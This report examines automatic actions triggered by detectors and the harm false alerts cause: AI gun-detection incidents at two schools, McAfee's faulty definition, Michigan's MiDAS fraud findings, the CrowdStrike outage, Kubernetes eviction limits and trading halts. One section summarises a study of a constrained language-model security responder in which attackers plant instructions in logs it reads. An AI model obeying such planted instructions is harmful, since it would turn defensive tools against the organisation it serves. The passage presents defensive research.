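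Suppose the lines would otherwise have started 100 fires in a year. A 68% reduction would then mean about 30 outages for every fire avoided. Most such fires stay small, and avoiding a small fire may not be worth 30 outages. Nearly all the benefit comes from preventing the few fires that would have become disasters, and a record of only a few years can't measure that benefit well. The harm from the outages is much easier to see, and it falls on rural customers who may need electricity to pump water or run medical equipment.

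As with the trains, a machine takes the urgent step and people control the return to normal service. This makes restoration safer, but it can also leave homes without power for hours after a momentary fault.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force introduced an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on its F-16 fighters in 2014. It is meant for pilots who have lost consciousness in a hard turn or lost track of the ground while concentrating on something else. A computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up sharply and then returns control to the pilot.

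The designers ranked three aims in order: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions was the system's purpose, but fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground deliberately, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them and so lose its protection.

The computer therefore waits until almost the last moment when it can still avoid the ground. A pilot in control would already have pulled up by then, so the delay removes most of the false positives, much as the longer delay did for defibrillators. It also leaves a small safety margin, with less room for error in the map or the predicted path.

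During a 2016 training flight over Arizona, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived at supersonic speed before its automatic recovery system pulled it up. The Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credit the system with saving at least a dozen pilots. Cases like the Arizona flight are unusually convincing evidence that the system saves lives, because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. Unnecessary pull-ups get far less publicity, so the public record is weaker evidence that they are rare.

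### Time, cost and reversal compared

| | Time available | Cost of a false action | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an outside address | Seconds to hours | Usually small, but a legitimate user may lose access | Easy once somebody notices |
| Searching a student's bag | Minutes | A short delay and a loss of privacy | The student walks on, but nobody can undo the search |
| Slowing trains | Up to 50 seconds, sometimes none | Delays of perhaps 20 minutes | Trains speed up after an inspection |
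| Cutting power | About a tenth of a second | Hours without electricity | A crew has to inspect the line |
| Pulling up an F-16 | A second or two | A brief interruption, more serious in combat | The pilot regains control within seconds |

The case for automatic action is strongest for the F-16, because there is little time to respond, the action ends quickly and the late trigger makes false positives rare. Power lines allow even less time, but a false action there does far more harm, so the case depends on how much fire damage the settings prevent. In Baltimore, people have time to check every alert and do so, but their review may be weak because they almost never find anything.

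The harm from wrongly stopping a train or shutting off a power line depends largely on how long people take to restore service. A utility that halved its inspection time would roughly halve the harm from each unnecessary outage without changing the detector. That may be easier than halving the number of false positives, and it would also shorten the outages that follow real faults.

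## Inquiries into false alerts that caused harm

Operating records give the number of alerts but seldom show how a mistake led to harm. Inquiries, lawsuits and company statements can show this step by step, but only for cases serious enough to draw scrutiny. In the two school cases below, an AI model raised the alert and people reviewed it before the police arrived. The other two systems, an antivirus program and a benefit-fraud detector, used simpler rules and acted without human review.

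### Kenwood High School: a cancelled alert that still brought police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student with a bag of Doritos was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, for a lift home from football practice. Omnilert, an AI system that searches images from the county's school cameras for guns, flagged the student as possibly armed. The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that the company's monitoring team looked at the image, thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school system. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* gives a timeline of what happened next.

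| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety managers and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

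Officers pointed guns at the student, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the crisp packet.

The first error was the false positive, and its cause is still unclear. The company blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it. Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated after complaints, attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand. The investigators found no racial bias in the software, but the student's grandfather disputes this. Reviewers corrected the false positive within two minutes, so it could not have led to the police response without a second error.

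That second error involved Kenwood's principal, who had no role in judging the alert. Under the school system's procedure, only the central safety office could validate or cancel an alert, and principals received a copy for information. The principal opened the text message, followed a link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. According to The Banner, the inspector general noted that a person zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

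The alert then lost information each time someone passed it on. Staff had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. An officer who knew the alarm came from a camera system with this record would have had good reason to look at the image first. But the officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds as if somebody had seen a gun. Ten of the 15 recipients of the original notification worked for the police department, so the police at least had a chance to learn that it was false.

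The school system had a rule that the safety office calls the police once it has validated an alert. The principal's report instead went through the school's officer to the precinct, and nobody on that route had to ask whether the safety office had validated the alert. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* describes a related warning from the inspector general that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

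Officials told investigators that principals had attended in-person training before the system went live, but could produce no attendance records, so the inspector general could not verify this. The inspector general recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with the company's app so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

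Sending alerts to fewer people looks like the most dependable of these remedies, because it doesn't require anyone to notice or remember anything. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product but sends alerts only to its security team. The team's director says it has had no false positives. He presumably means that none has reached the police, since he also describes phoning parents about toy weapons. His team still consults principals, but it sends them a picture and asks who the student is. The team can then use a principal's knowledge of the school without making the principal decide whether a gun is real.

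### What the Kenwood lawsuit adds

On 17 November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and others for negligence, false arrest and violations of their constitutional rights. They want damages and a ban on the system until the county improves its training and procedures. No court has yet ruled on their allegations.

According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026), the complaint alleges that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, took a screenshot and sent it to the school's officer. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* also reports allegations that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the responding officers had the picture but did not examine it before drawing their guns.

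The inspector general concluded that the principal hadn't seen the cancellation, so "overrode" may be the wrong word. If that is right, a clearer display might have been enough, such as a link that opened a page marked "cancelled" instead of the original video. If the principal knew of the cancellation but doubted it, the county would instead need a rule about who may reopen a closed alert and whom they must ask. Omnilert has apologised to the students and says that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. But its software cannot recall a screenshot, so the police would also need a way to check an alert's current status.

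The complaint also says that the alert had a confidence of 90%. Fewer than 1% of all alerts needed the police, so the county would have to check the model's calibration before treating 90% confidence as a 90% chance of a gun.

Some coverage, including The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, reports the inspector general's figure as the share of alerts that were false positives, 99%. That is not quite what the figure measures, because an alert about a realistic toy gun may also need no police. The students' lawyer says there are 12 false positives a day across the county. That would be about one every two years for each of the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted. As in the first worked example, rare mistakes can still make up nearly all the alerts.

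### Lawton Chiles Middle School: a reviewer who agreed with the alert

On 9 December 2025, a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, walked down a hallway with a clarinet. The school's cameras fed the ZeroEyes gun detector, which sends any suspicious image to the company's staff. A reviewer confirmed the alert about the clarinet, the school went into lockdown, and police came.

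The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) uses the police report to describe the search. An officer looked through classrooms for a man in camouflage with a suspected rifle, but found nobody and heard no commotion. After a closer review of the image, dispatchers told the officer that the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer found the student among those hiding in the band room.

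The student was dressed as a soldier from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025) adds that the costume included a tactical vest and that the student held the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. The costume makes the mistake much easier to understand, but the principal's letter to families mentioned an instrument held as a weapon and not the clothing. One parent complained that, as a result, people were joking that a tuba would shut the school next.

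The model made the first error, and the reviewer who was supposed to catch it confirmed it. At Kenwood, by contrast, the county's reviewers caught the error but someone else revived the alert. ZeroEyes employs reviewers with military or police experience, who may well be good at recognising guns. But a reviewer at a remote centre was unlikely to know that it was dress-up day, which anyone at the school could have told them. The security analysts who received the "drop table" alerts also lacked local knowledge.

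The image also seems to have given grounds for doubt, since dispatchers recognised the possible instrument when they looked more closely, though they had more time than the first reviewer and already knew that the officer had found no gunman. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that when a computer has just flagged a gun and reviewers believe that seconds matter, they will lean towards calling the object a gun. The laboratory findings on automation bias support this, although nobody has published how often ZeroEyes' reviewers reject an alert.

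The company denies that anyone made a mistake. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo said that sending the police was better than not sending them, and that school and police officials want an alert if there is "a fraction of a doubt". By the expected-value rule, acting on a 1% chance of a gun makes sense only if responding to a real gun prevents more than 99 times as much harm as responding to a false alert causes. That is plausible if the response would stop a shooting and a false alert means ten minutes of hiding in a classroom. It is harder to defend if a false alert can lead to what happened at Kenwood, where armed officers surrounded teenagers who might have run.

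The lockdown and the police response at Lawton Chiles could also have depended on different evidence. A lockdown can start at once and end within minutes, while someone at the school checks the live cameras and tells the police what they are looking for. The principal wrote that the student's behaviour had triggered the "Code Red", so it is unclear whether anyone at the school decided on the lockdown or had a chance to stop it.

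### McAfee: one wrong file on thousands of computers

Antivirus software usually recognises malware from a list of definitions, which the vendor updates often and customers' computers install automatically. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released definition file 5958, meant to detect the virus W32/Wecorl.a. The definition also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows file that runs many of the system's background services. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, confirmed that the fault affected computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3.

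The antivirus program then blocked and quarantined the file, as it would have done with a real virus, and this made the computer shut down, according to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* (2010). Krebs on Security (2010) reported that some machines restarted repeatedly and others lost their network connection. McAfee had released the DAT file at 9 a.m. on the US east coast, as offices were opening, and by early afternoon a thread about it on the company's support forum had more than 27,000 views.

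State police in Kentucky and the police and fire departments in Lexington reported problems. Several hospital emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries, according to eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines*. McAfee soon issued a file that suppressed the false detection, and staff could then restore the Windows file from quarantine. But computers that keep restarting or have no network connection cannot easily download a correction, so technicians presumably had to repair many of them by hand.

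McAfee first said that the update had passed its quality tests. By the next evening, an executive quoted in the news report *McAfee* (2010) was blaming a recent change to the company's testing environment. 404 Tech Support (2010), a blog whose writer attended a presentation by a visiting McAfee engineer, reports that an experienced engineer had altered the test setup to match that of a government defence customer, and nobody had changed it back. The altered setup hid the fault on the affected version of Windows. This account is second-hand, but it fits both of the company's statements, since the update could pass a test that no longer resembled most customers' computers.

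The earliest known error was the failure to restore the test setup, which did no harm until a faulty definition arrived. The definition wrongly flagged only one file, but this produced thousands of false positives because every computer with the same version of Windows had that file and received the same instruction. The overall false-positive rate would hardly have changed, but counting the computers that depended on the file would have revealed the danger immediately.

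Two further checks could have limited the damage. The first was a staged release, which sends an update to a few machines before the rest and would probably have exposed the fault. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 raised the same issue. The second was to require a person's approval before the program quarantined an essential Windows file. Viruses do attack such files, so waiting for approval would have left some real infections in place longer, but in this case the automatic response disabled the computer more reliably than many viruses would have.

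### MiDAS: fraud findings that nobody reviewed

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared what people told the agency with what employers reported, and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. Until August 2015, it could issue a fraud finding without an employee reviewing the case.

Some mismatches arose because employers reported wages by the quarter and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the remaining seven. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the person would seem to have hidden $500 in every week of unemployment, even though the employer's report was also accurate.

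The system next sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they didn't answer within ten days, the system could record fraud by default, although fraud normally requires deliberate deception and an unanswered message is not evidence of that. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

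The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the software had made alone and judged 93% of them wrong. In a larger review, completed in 2017, it judged 85% of about 40,000 such findings wrong. A person had been involved in some way in about 22,600 other findings, and 44% of those were wrong. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

The 44% figure is the most useful of the three for anyone planning to add a human check. Even with employees involved, nearly half the findings were wrong. The drop from 85% to 44% can't all be credited to the employees either, because the cases they handled may have been different from the start. An employee who saw the same averaged wages and unanswered questionnaire would have had little reason to disagree with the software. A useful review would have needed new evidence, such as weekly pay records or a phone call to the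 claimant.

The findings were also not urgent. The agency had already paid the benefits, sometimes years before, so waiting a few more weeks would have cost it very little. In the notation used earlier, $B(t)$ was almost equal to $B$. With only 15% of the findings correct, issuing them automatically would have been worthwhile only if a right finding did more than 5.7 times as much good as a wrong one did harm. That seems unlikely, since the penalty could cost someone their wages and tax refund.

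The design also made its mistakes hard to notice. People who never saw the questionnaire might not learn of the finding until the state took their money, and by then the normal period for an appeal could have passed. If the agency had judged the system by the number of successful appeals, it would have counted many of these people as correctly accused. McAfee's customers, by contrast, knew within hours that something was wrong because their computers had stopped working.

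### The disputed cause of the November 2026 outages

On Friday 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for hours. Banks and Microsoft services also had outages around that time. The agency had introduced an AI tool for planning air routes only days before, and many people suspected a connection.

*Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes two conflicting official accounts of the outages. Transportation secretary Sean Duffy blamed a contractor, L3Harris, for a network upgrade carried out on a busy Friday afternoon, and said that AI was not responsible. Homeland Security secretary Markwayne Mullin then suggested on television that AI probably was responsible, based on a conversation with "one guy in the tech industry", whom he did not name. He theorized that AI programs work too fast for older systems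 and that each repair they make causes further faults.

Duffy's explanation identifies a specific change to one network, which investigators can check against the maintenance records. But Duffy's department oversees the aviation agency, so it has an interest in blaming a contractor. The full cause was still unclear when Tangermann wrote.

It is also doubtful that there was a wave of outages to explain. Rob Karas, an official at the cybersecurity agency CISA, said that his team had compared that week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found only a slight increase (MeriTalk (2026)). This count doesn't measure severity, since it gives a grounded air fleet the same weight as a minor fault, but it weakens the argument that something new must be causing outages everywhere.

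The four earlier cases have much better evidence about cause, but even there a phrase like "AI sent the police" leaves a lot out. At Kenwood, it took both the AI system's alert and the principal's report to bring the police. For the ground stop, nobody has publicly shown that an AI system was involved at any step. An organisation that blamed AI too early might suspend a harmless tool and leave the faulty upgrade procedure in place.

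### Failures that get investigated and successes that don't

Investigators examined one Kenwood alert out of thousands, and they chose it because the police had pointed guns at a student. Every case chosen this way contains a failed check, whether reviewers stop half of all false alerts or 99.9% of them. The Kenwood inquiry is therefore good evidence that a cancelled alert can still bring armed police, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

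Successes are harder to examine. Baltimore County's school system says it and the police showed a councilman examples in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but it did not describe them in its public statement. Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* reports that Seminole County, which includes Lawton Chiles, pays $250,000 for its system and would not disclose whether the system had ever stopped a threat. Districts can have good reasons to keep such cases private, particularly when they involve children, but they could publish yearly counts of alerts, cancellations, police calls and real guns found without identifying anyone.

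Misses do get attention when someone is killed. In January 2025 a student shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a survivor has sued the company. Omnilert's chief executive said that the gun had not been visible to the cameras, so the software had not failed to recognise it. Even if so, the school was as unprotected as if the software had failed. A lower alert threshold would not have helped at Antioch if no camera showed the gun, and a higher one would have prevented the Kenwood alert only if it had been above that alert's score, which was 90% according to the complaint.

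Officials and companies in both school cases also said that their systems had worked as intended. Baltimore County's superintendent told CBS News, in *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, that the program was supposed to raise an alert and let people judge it. This is a fair description of the individual parts, since the detector passed on a doubtful image and the safety office cancelled the alert. The failure was in the connection between the safety office, the principal and the police, so testing the detector or the reviewers separately would have missed it.

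The county could look for more failures of this kind before anyone is hurt. Its records may show how many people opened an alert after it was cancelled, and it could ask each of them whether they had realised this. If dozens had not, Kenwood was one case of a common mistake that usually did no harm. If only the principal had missed the cancellation, changing the procedure for every school might achieve less than the inquiry suggests.

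## Technical limits on what a wrong automatic action can disrupt

McAfee's faulty definition disabled thousands of computers because nothing limited how many it could reach. An action's blast radius is how much of an operation it can affect. An organisation can reduce the blast radius without a more accurate detector, but every method has drawbacks, and some limits can themselves cause disruption.

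### Voting between sensors

Many chemical plants have a safety-instrumented system, separate from the ordinary controls, that shuts the process down when a measurement such as pressure reaches a dangerous level. An unnecessary shutdown is expensive, and restarting a plant has its own risks. Designers therefore often install three sensors and have the system shut the process down only if at least two show a dangerous level.

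Suppose each sensor wrongly reports danger in 1% of checks, and the sensors' errors are independent. With $p = 0.01$, the chance that at least two are wrong at once is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

or about 0.03%. The first term covers the three possible pairs, and the second covers all three sensors being wrong together. The same calculation works for misses.

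| Rule for shutting down | False shutdowns | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by nearly doubling the other. A third sensor reduces both.

These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. One technician may have calibrated all three wrongly, or a frost may block all three at once, which is called a common-cause failure. If a tenth of each sensor's errors affect all three together, the rate of false shutdowns rises to about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent sensors. Adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared errors alone account for 0.1%. Designers instead use different types of instrument, in different places and with separate wiring.

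AI models trained on the same data probably share far more than a tenth of their errors. If the data include few overnight emergency repairs, every model may mistake such a repair for an attack. If the three models share half their false positives, voting cuts the rate of wrong actions only from 1% to about 0.5%. The model in Canale's security simulation repeated all its verdicts when run again, so three copies of it would have amounted to a single vote.

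In the first worked example, two-of-three voting between independent detectors would cut false positives from 1,000 to about 3 per million checks and raise precision from 9% to 97%. If the detectors shared a tenth of their errors, about 100 false positives would remain and precision would be about 50%. A team can measure the overlap by running its detectors on the same 10,000 harmless cases and counting how often at least two are wrong. If each detector has a 1% error rate, the count would be about 3 for independent detectors, and a count of 50 would mean that they share about half their errors.

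Detectors that use different evidence, such as login records and file contents, are more likely to be independent. But an attack that leaves traces in only one kind of record can't get two votes, so the team may need to let a single detector act on some types of attack. Voting also delays the response until a second detector has reported.

### Caps on the number of actions

Kubernetes is widely used open-source software that runs programs across a group of computers, called nodes. If a node stops responding, Kubernetes evicts the programs on it so they can restart on other nodes. But the node may be working normally behind a broken network connection. If many nodes seem to fail at once, the network or the monitoring is a likely cause, and moving all their programs could turn a false alarm into an outage.

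Kubernetes' *Nodes*, part of the documentation for version 1.35, describes how the software limits evictions by default:

1. It checks each node every five seconds. When a node becomes unreachable, the software waits five minutes before the first eviction.
2. It normally clears at most 0.1 nodes a second, or one every ten seconds.
3. It calculates the share of unhealthy nodes in each availability zone, a group of machines that the cloud provider keeps separate so that zones don't all fail together.
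4. If that share reaches 55%, evictions stop in clusters of 50 nodes or fewer. In larger clusters, they slow to 0.01 nodes a second, or one every 100 seconds.
5. If every node in one zone is unhealthy but other zones still work, evictions continue at the normal rate, because the reason for having several zones is to move work out of a failed one.
6. If every node in every zone is unhealthy, evictions stop, on the assumption that the monitoring software has lost its connection to the nodes.

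Suppose 60 of the 100 nodes in one zone of a large cluster seem unhealthy. In ten minutes, Kubernetes would clear all 60 at the normal rate and six at the reduced rate. The reduced rate gives an engineer a chance to find a broken network switch before many programs have moved, but if the 60 nodes really have failed, it makes some programs wait much longer to restart. Even then, evicting too much at once can overload the cluster and slow recovery, according to Huawei Cloud's *Node Eviction Rate*.

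The thresholds can also produce odd results. A fault that affects 50% of a zone doesn't trigger the slowdown, and a zone with 99 of 100 nodes unhealthy empties at a tenth of the speed of one with all 100 unhealthy. The normal rate would still let the system empty 8,640 nodes a day, so a speed cap limits the total damage only if someone intervenes in the extra time.

A security team could similarly allow ten automatic isolations an hour and require approval for any more. The team would have to count them centrally, because McAfee's program quarantined a single file on each computer, which would have looked unremarkable on its own.

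Ransomware spreading to 500 computers is hard to distinguish from a faulty detector isolating 500 healthy ones. Kubernetes can reasonably treat the apparent failure of most of its machines as a possible network problem, but attackers deliberately hit many machines at once. An attacker who knew about a cap on automatic isolations could trigger harmless ones first to use it up. Reaching the cap should therefore alert a person immediately, and the most important systems may need a separate allowance.

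### Approved actions and protected equipment

Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, let a language model choose from six responses to a security alert: blocking a network address, stopping a program, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user account, or running a script from an approved template. The model names the action and its target, and ordinary software writes the command. That software first checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right format, then scans the finished command for unapproved programs and suspicious characters. It also limits the number of actions per cycle and imposes a waiting period before the same rule can trigger action against the same target again.

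One reason for this strictness is that attackers can put instructions to the model in the logs it reads, for example inside a web request. The system caught 94.5% of 200 such attempts with an added filter and 25% without it, and the filter wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But the filter raised the median processing time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Putting a smaller model in front cut the time to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attempts caught fell to 58%. The list of approved actions limits what attackers can do when an attempt gets through.

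In a live test, 54 alerts led the model to propose 41 actions, all of which the system held for human approval. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block an attacker who was guessing passwords. One was meant to stop a malicious program but named the wrong target, and the format check would have rejected it. The other four responded to a stolen account by proposing to block the attacker's address instead of disabling the account, so the attacker could have logged in again from another address. Koutidis and colleagues count these four as a success for the list of approved actions, because the model could not go outside it. The list prevents bizarre actions but does not ensure that the model chooses the right one, and a format check would accept the address of the company's own payment server as a target to block.

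A list of protected addresses can prevent software from automatically blocking equipment that should stay connected. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* describes a system for school and university networks, where many users may share one address and a wrong block could cut them all off. The software checks the list when it first processes an alert and again immediately before it acts, in case someone has added the address in the meantime. However, an attacker who takes over a protected machine also gets the protection, so alerts about such machines need a person who can respond quickly.

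The same system sorts alerts by severity using fixed rules rather than a language model. Low-risk events go on a watchlist, and repeated activity can raise their level. Medium-risk events wait for approval. The software can act on high-risk events immediately if the current policy and safety checks allow it, so the most severe alerts may get the least human review before the software acts.

An alert's severity measures how bad the attack would be if the alert were true. It is a poor guide to whether the alert is true or how much harm a wrong response would do. A gun in a school is about as severe as an alert can be, yet fewer than 1% of Baltimore County's gun alerts required a call to the police. Automating by severity makes sense if severe attacks also move fastest, but it seems better to consider the proposed action as well, so that a severe but doubtful alert can trigger a mild response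 while a person checks it.

The software followed its rules in all the laboratory tests, but the researchers did not measure how often those rules led to a wrong response. They also tested whether a language model improved the written analysis that accompanies each alert. Fixed reference text met all the automatic validity criteria in all 30 cases. Adding the model's output lowered this to 18 of 30 and took about 38 seconds longer. The model was very small, and a current one would probably do better, but the result is a good reason to check whether a step needs a model.

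### Temporary actions and rollback

An automatic response can begin with a step that is easy to reverse, such as slowing traffic from an address before blocking it. It can also expire automatically. If a wrong block would otherwise last eight hours before anyone noticed, a 30-minute limit cuts the interruption by about 94%.

Correct blocks expire too, so they must be renewed if the attack continues. If the detector that triggered a block can also renew it, wrong blocks will often be renewed, because the harmless activity that triggered them is probably still going on. Renewal should therefore require a person or a different kind of evidence.

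A rollback returns a system to its previous state. It can fail if the action also removed the means of reversing it, as happened to McAfee customers whose computers lost their network connection. Even a successful rollback doesn't recover the work that the action interrupted.

If the software crashes during an action, its records may not show whether it has already added a block. After a restart, the system for school and university networks compares its records with the firewall. If it finds the block, it marks the action as complete. Otherwise, it holds the incident for a person instead of repeating an action that may already have taken effect. It handled both test cases correctly.

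### Falling back when alert rates change

An organisation can also turn off automatic action when the number of alerts leaves its normal range. In the earlier address-blocking example, the detector normally raised about 1,100 alerts per million checks. If the number of real attacks stays the same, reviewing first becomes better than acting at once above about 1,260 alerts per million checks, and acting at once becomes a net loss above about 2,080. Ordinary variation might keep triggering a limit of 1,260 because it is close to the usual number, while a limit of 2,000 would allow many more wrong blocks before automatic action stopped.

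Staff cannot tell from the alert count alone whether the detector is failing or attacks have increased. An extra 1,000 real attacks would also bring the total to about 2,100, and automatic blocking would then be more valuable than usual. Staff could distinguish the two cases by quickly checking 20 randomly chosen alerts. About one would be a real attack if the detector were failing, and about ten if attacks had increased.

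An unusually low count is also worth checking, because a broken sensor may raise no alerts. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these counts, as the drift in Canale's malware classifier showed.

The fallback has to work without the model. In a factory, it may be a conventional controller with fixed settings. The system for school and university networks already uses fixed rules to choose its response, so if the language model stops working, only the written analysis changes. If the fallback is a person, Bainbridge's warning about unused skills applies, so staff need practice before the model fails.

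### Staged release and the CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software detects attacks on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the company released a faulty update to Falcon's detection rules. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then the fault had disabled millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* describes disruption to air travel, health care and business around the world.

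CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule that had 21 fields, when the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for nearly five months because every earlier rule of this type accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. One of the rules released on 19 July required a particular value in that field. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

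Several checks had the same blind spot and missed the mismatch. The tests accepted anything in the last field, and the program that validated new rules assumed that the software would supply all 21 values.

The faulty update was a set of behavioural rules, not an AI model, and the crash was not a false positive. CrowdStrike already released its AI models and other core software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company relied on earlier tests, its validation program and the success of previous rules when it released the July rules. Its planned remedies included releasing such rules gradually.

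If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of computers and waited two hours, roughly 1% of the computers would have been at risk. But a first group can reveal a fault only if it includes machines that the fault affects. If a share $q$ of all computers is vulnerable, the chance that a random group of $n$ includes at least one is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If a new rule mistakes a legitimate program for malware, and one computer in 1,000 has that program, a first group of 1,000 computers has a 63% chance of including at least one computer with it. A group of 3,000 has a 95% chance. McAfee's fault affected one version of Windows, so a first group without that version would not have revealed the fault, whatever the group's size.

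Staging can also miss a fault that only a later event triggers. The Falcon software with the missing value, for example, had gone through a staged release in February 2024. Waiting between stages also leaves most customers without the new protection for longer.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every new rule and releases it to successively larger groups, waiting after each step. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can set different schedules for test machines and critical systems, or stay on a particular version of the rules. The software can also detect repeated crashes and switch to a safe mode.

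Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) says that the company's antivirus partners must now release updates gradually and monitor the effects. These requirements took effect on 1 April 2025, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). Microsoft has also begun a private preview of a system that runs antivirus software outside the kernel, where a bug would stop the antivirus program but leave Windows running. CrowdStrike argues that access to the kernel remains critical because attackers operate there too.

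Recovery may matter as much as prevention. Withdrawing the update took little more than an hour, but computers that had already crashed still needed repair. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number were back online. In August 2025, Microsoft released a tool that can send a repair to computers that are unable to start Windows. The companies describe what these features should do, but a record of faulty updates the features had stopped would be stronger evidence.

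### Trading halts on 24 August 2015

US stock exchanges automatically pause trading in a security if its price moves too fast. They adopted the current system after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Moise and Flaherty (2017) explain in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that the system sets a band around the average price of the previous five minutes and prevents trades outside it. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes on every exchange and then restarts with an auction. The 15-second wait filters out brief disturbances, much like the longer delay in the defibrillator trial.

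The system faced its first severe test on 24 August 2015. SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a staff report from the US markets regulator, describes steep falls even before trading opened at 9:30 a.m. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares, while 80% of all such products had none. According to ICI, the fund industry's trade body, some halts came within a minute of trading opening or reopening.

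A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because trading firms called market makers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this safely, they need current prices for both and the ability to trade both. On 24 August, halts in some securities left market makers without the prices and trades they needed to deal safely in others, so they offered to buy and sell less. Prices could then move further and trigger more halts. In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) review, Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) concluded that the halts had slowed the selling but that their number and speed had also made it harder for prices to recover.

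The halts did not start the fall. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the halts in funds to a surge in trading and a drop in the number of shares on offer to buy or sell. No comparison market ran without halts, so the evidence can't show whether investors would have done better without them. But it suggests that a limit which works well for one security can cause trouble when it affects hundreds of connected ones.

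Computer networks have similar connections. If software isolates a login server, logins on other computers may start to fail, which could trigger more alerts and more isolations. Testing one isolation at a time would miss this, so a team should also simulate many at once.

A change in the width of the price bands seems to have added to the problem. At the time, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of trading, so a price acceptable at 9:44 could be outside the band at 9:45. The Security Traders Association (2019) argued that this sudden tightening impeded the recovery. In earlier data, Moise and Flaherty had found that pauses were concentrated in the first 15 minutes and the five minutes after the bands narrowed. Prices often returned to the previous band after a pause, which suggests that a brief shortage of buyers or sellers, rather than a lasting change in value, caused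 many of the pauses.

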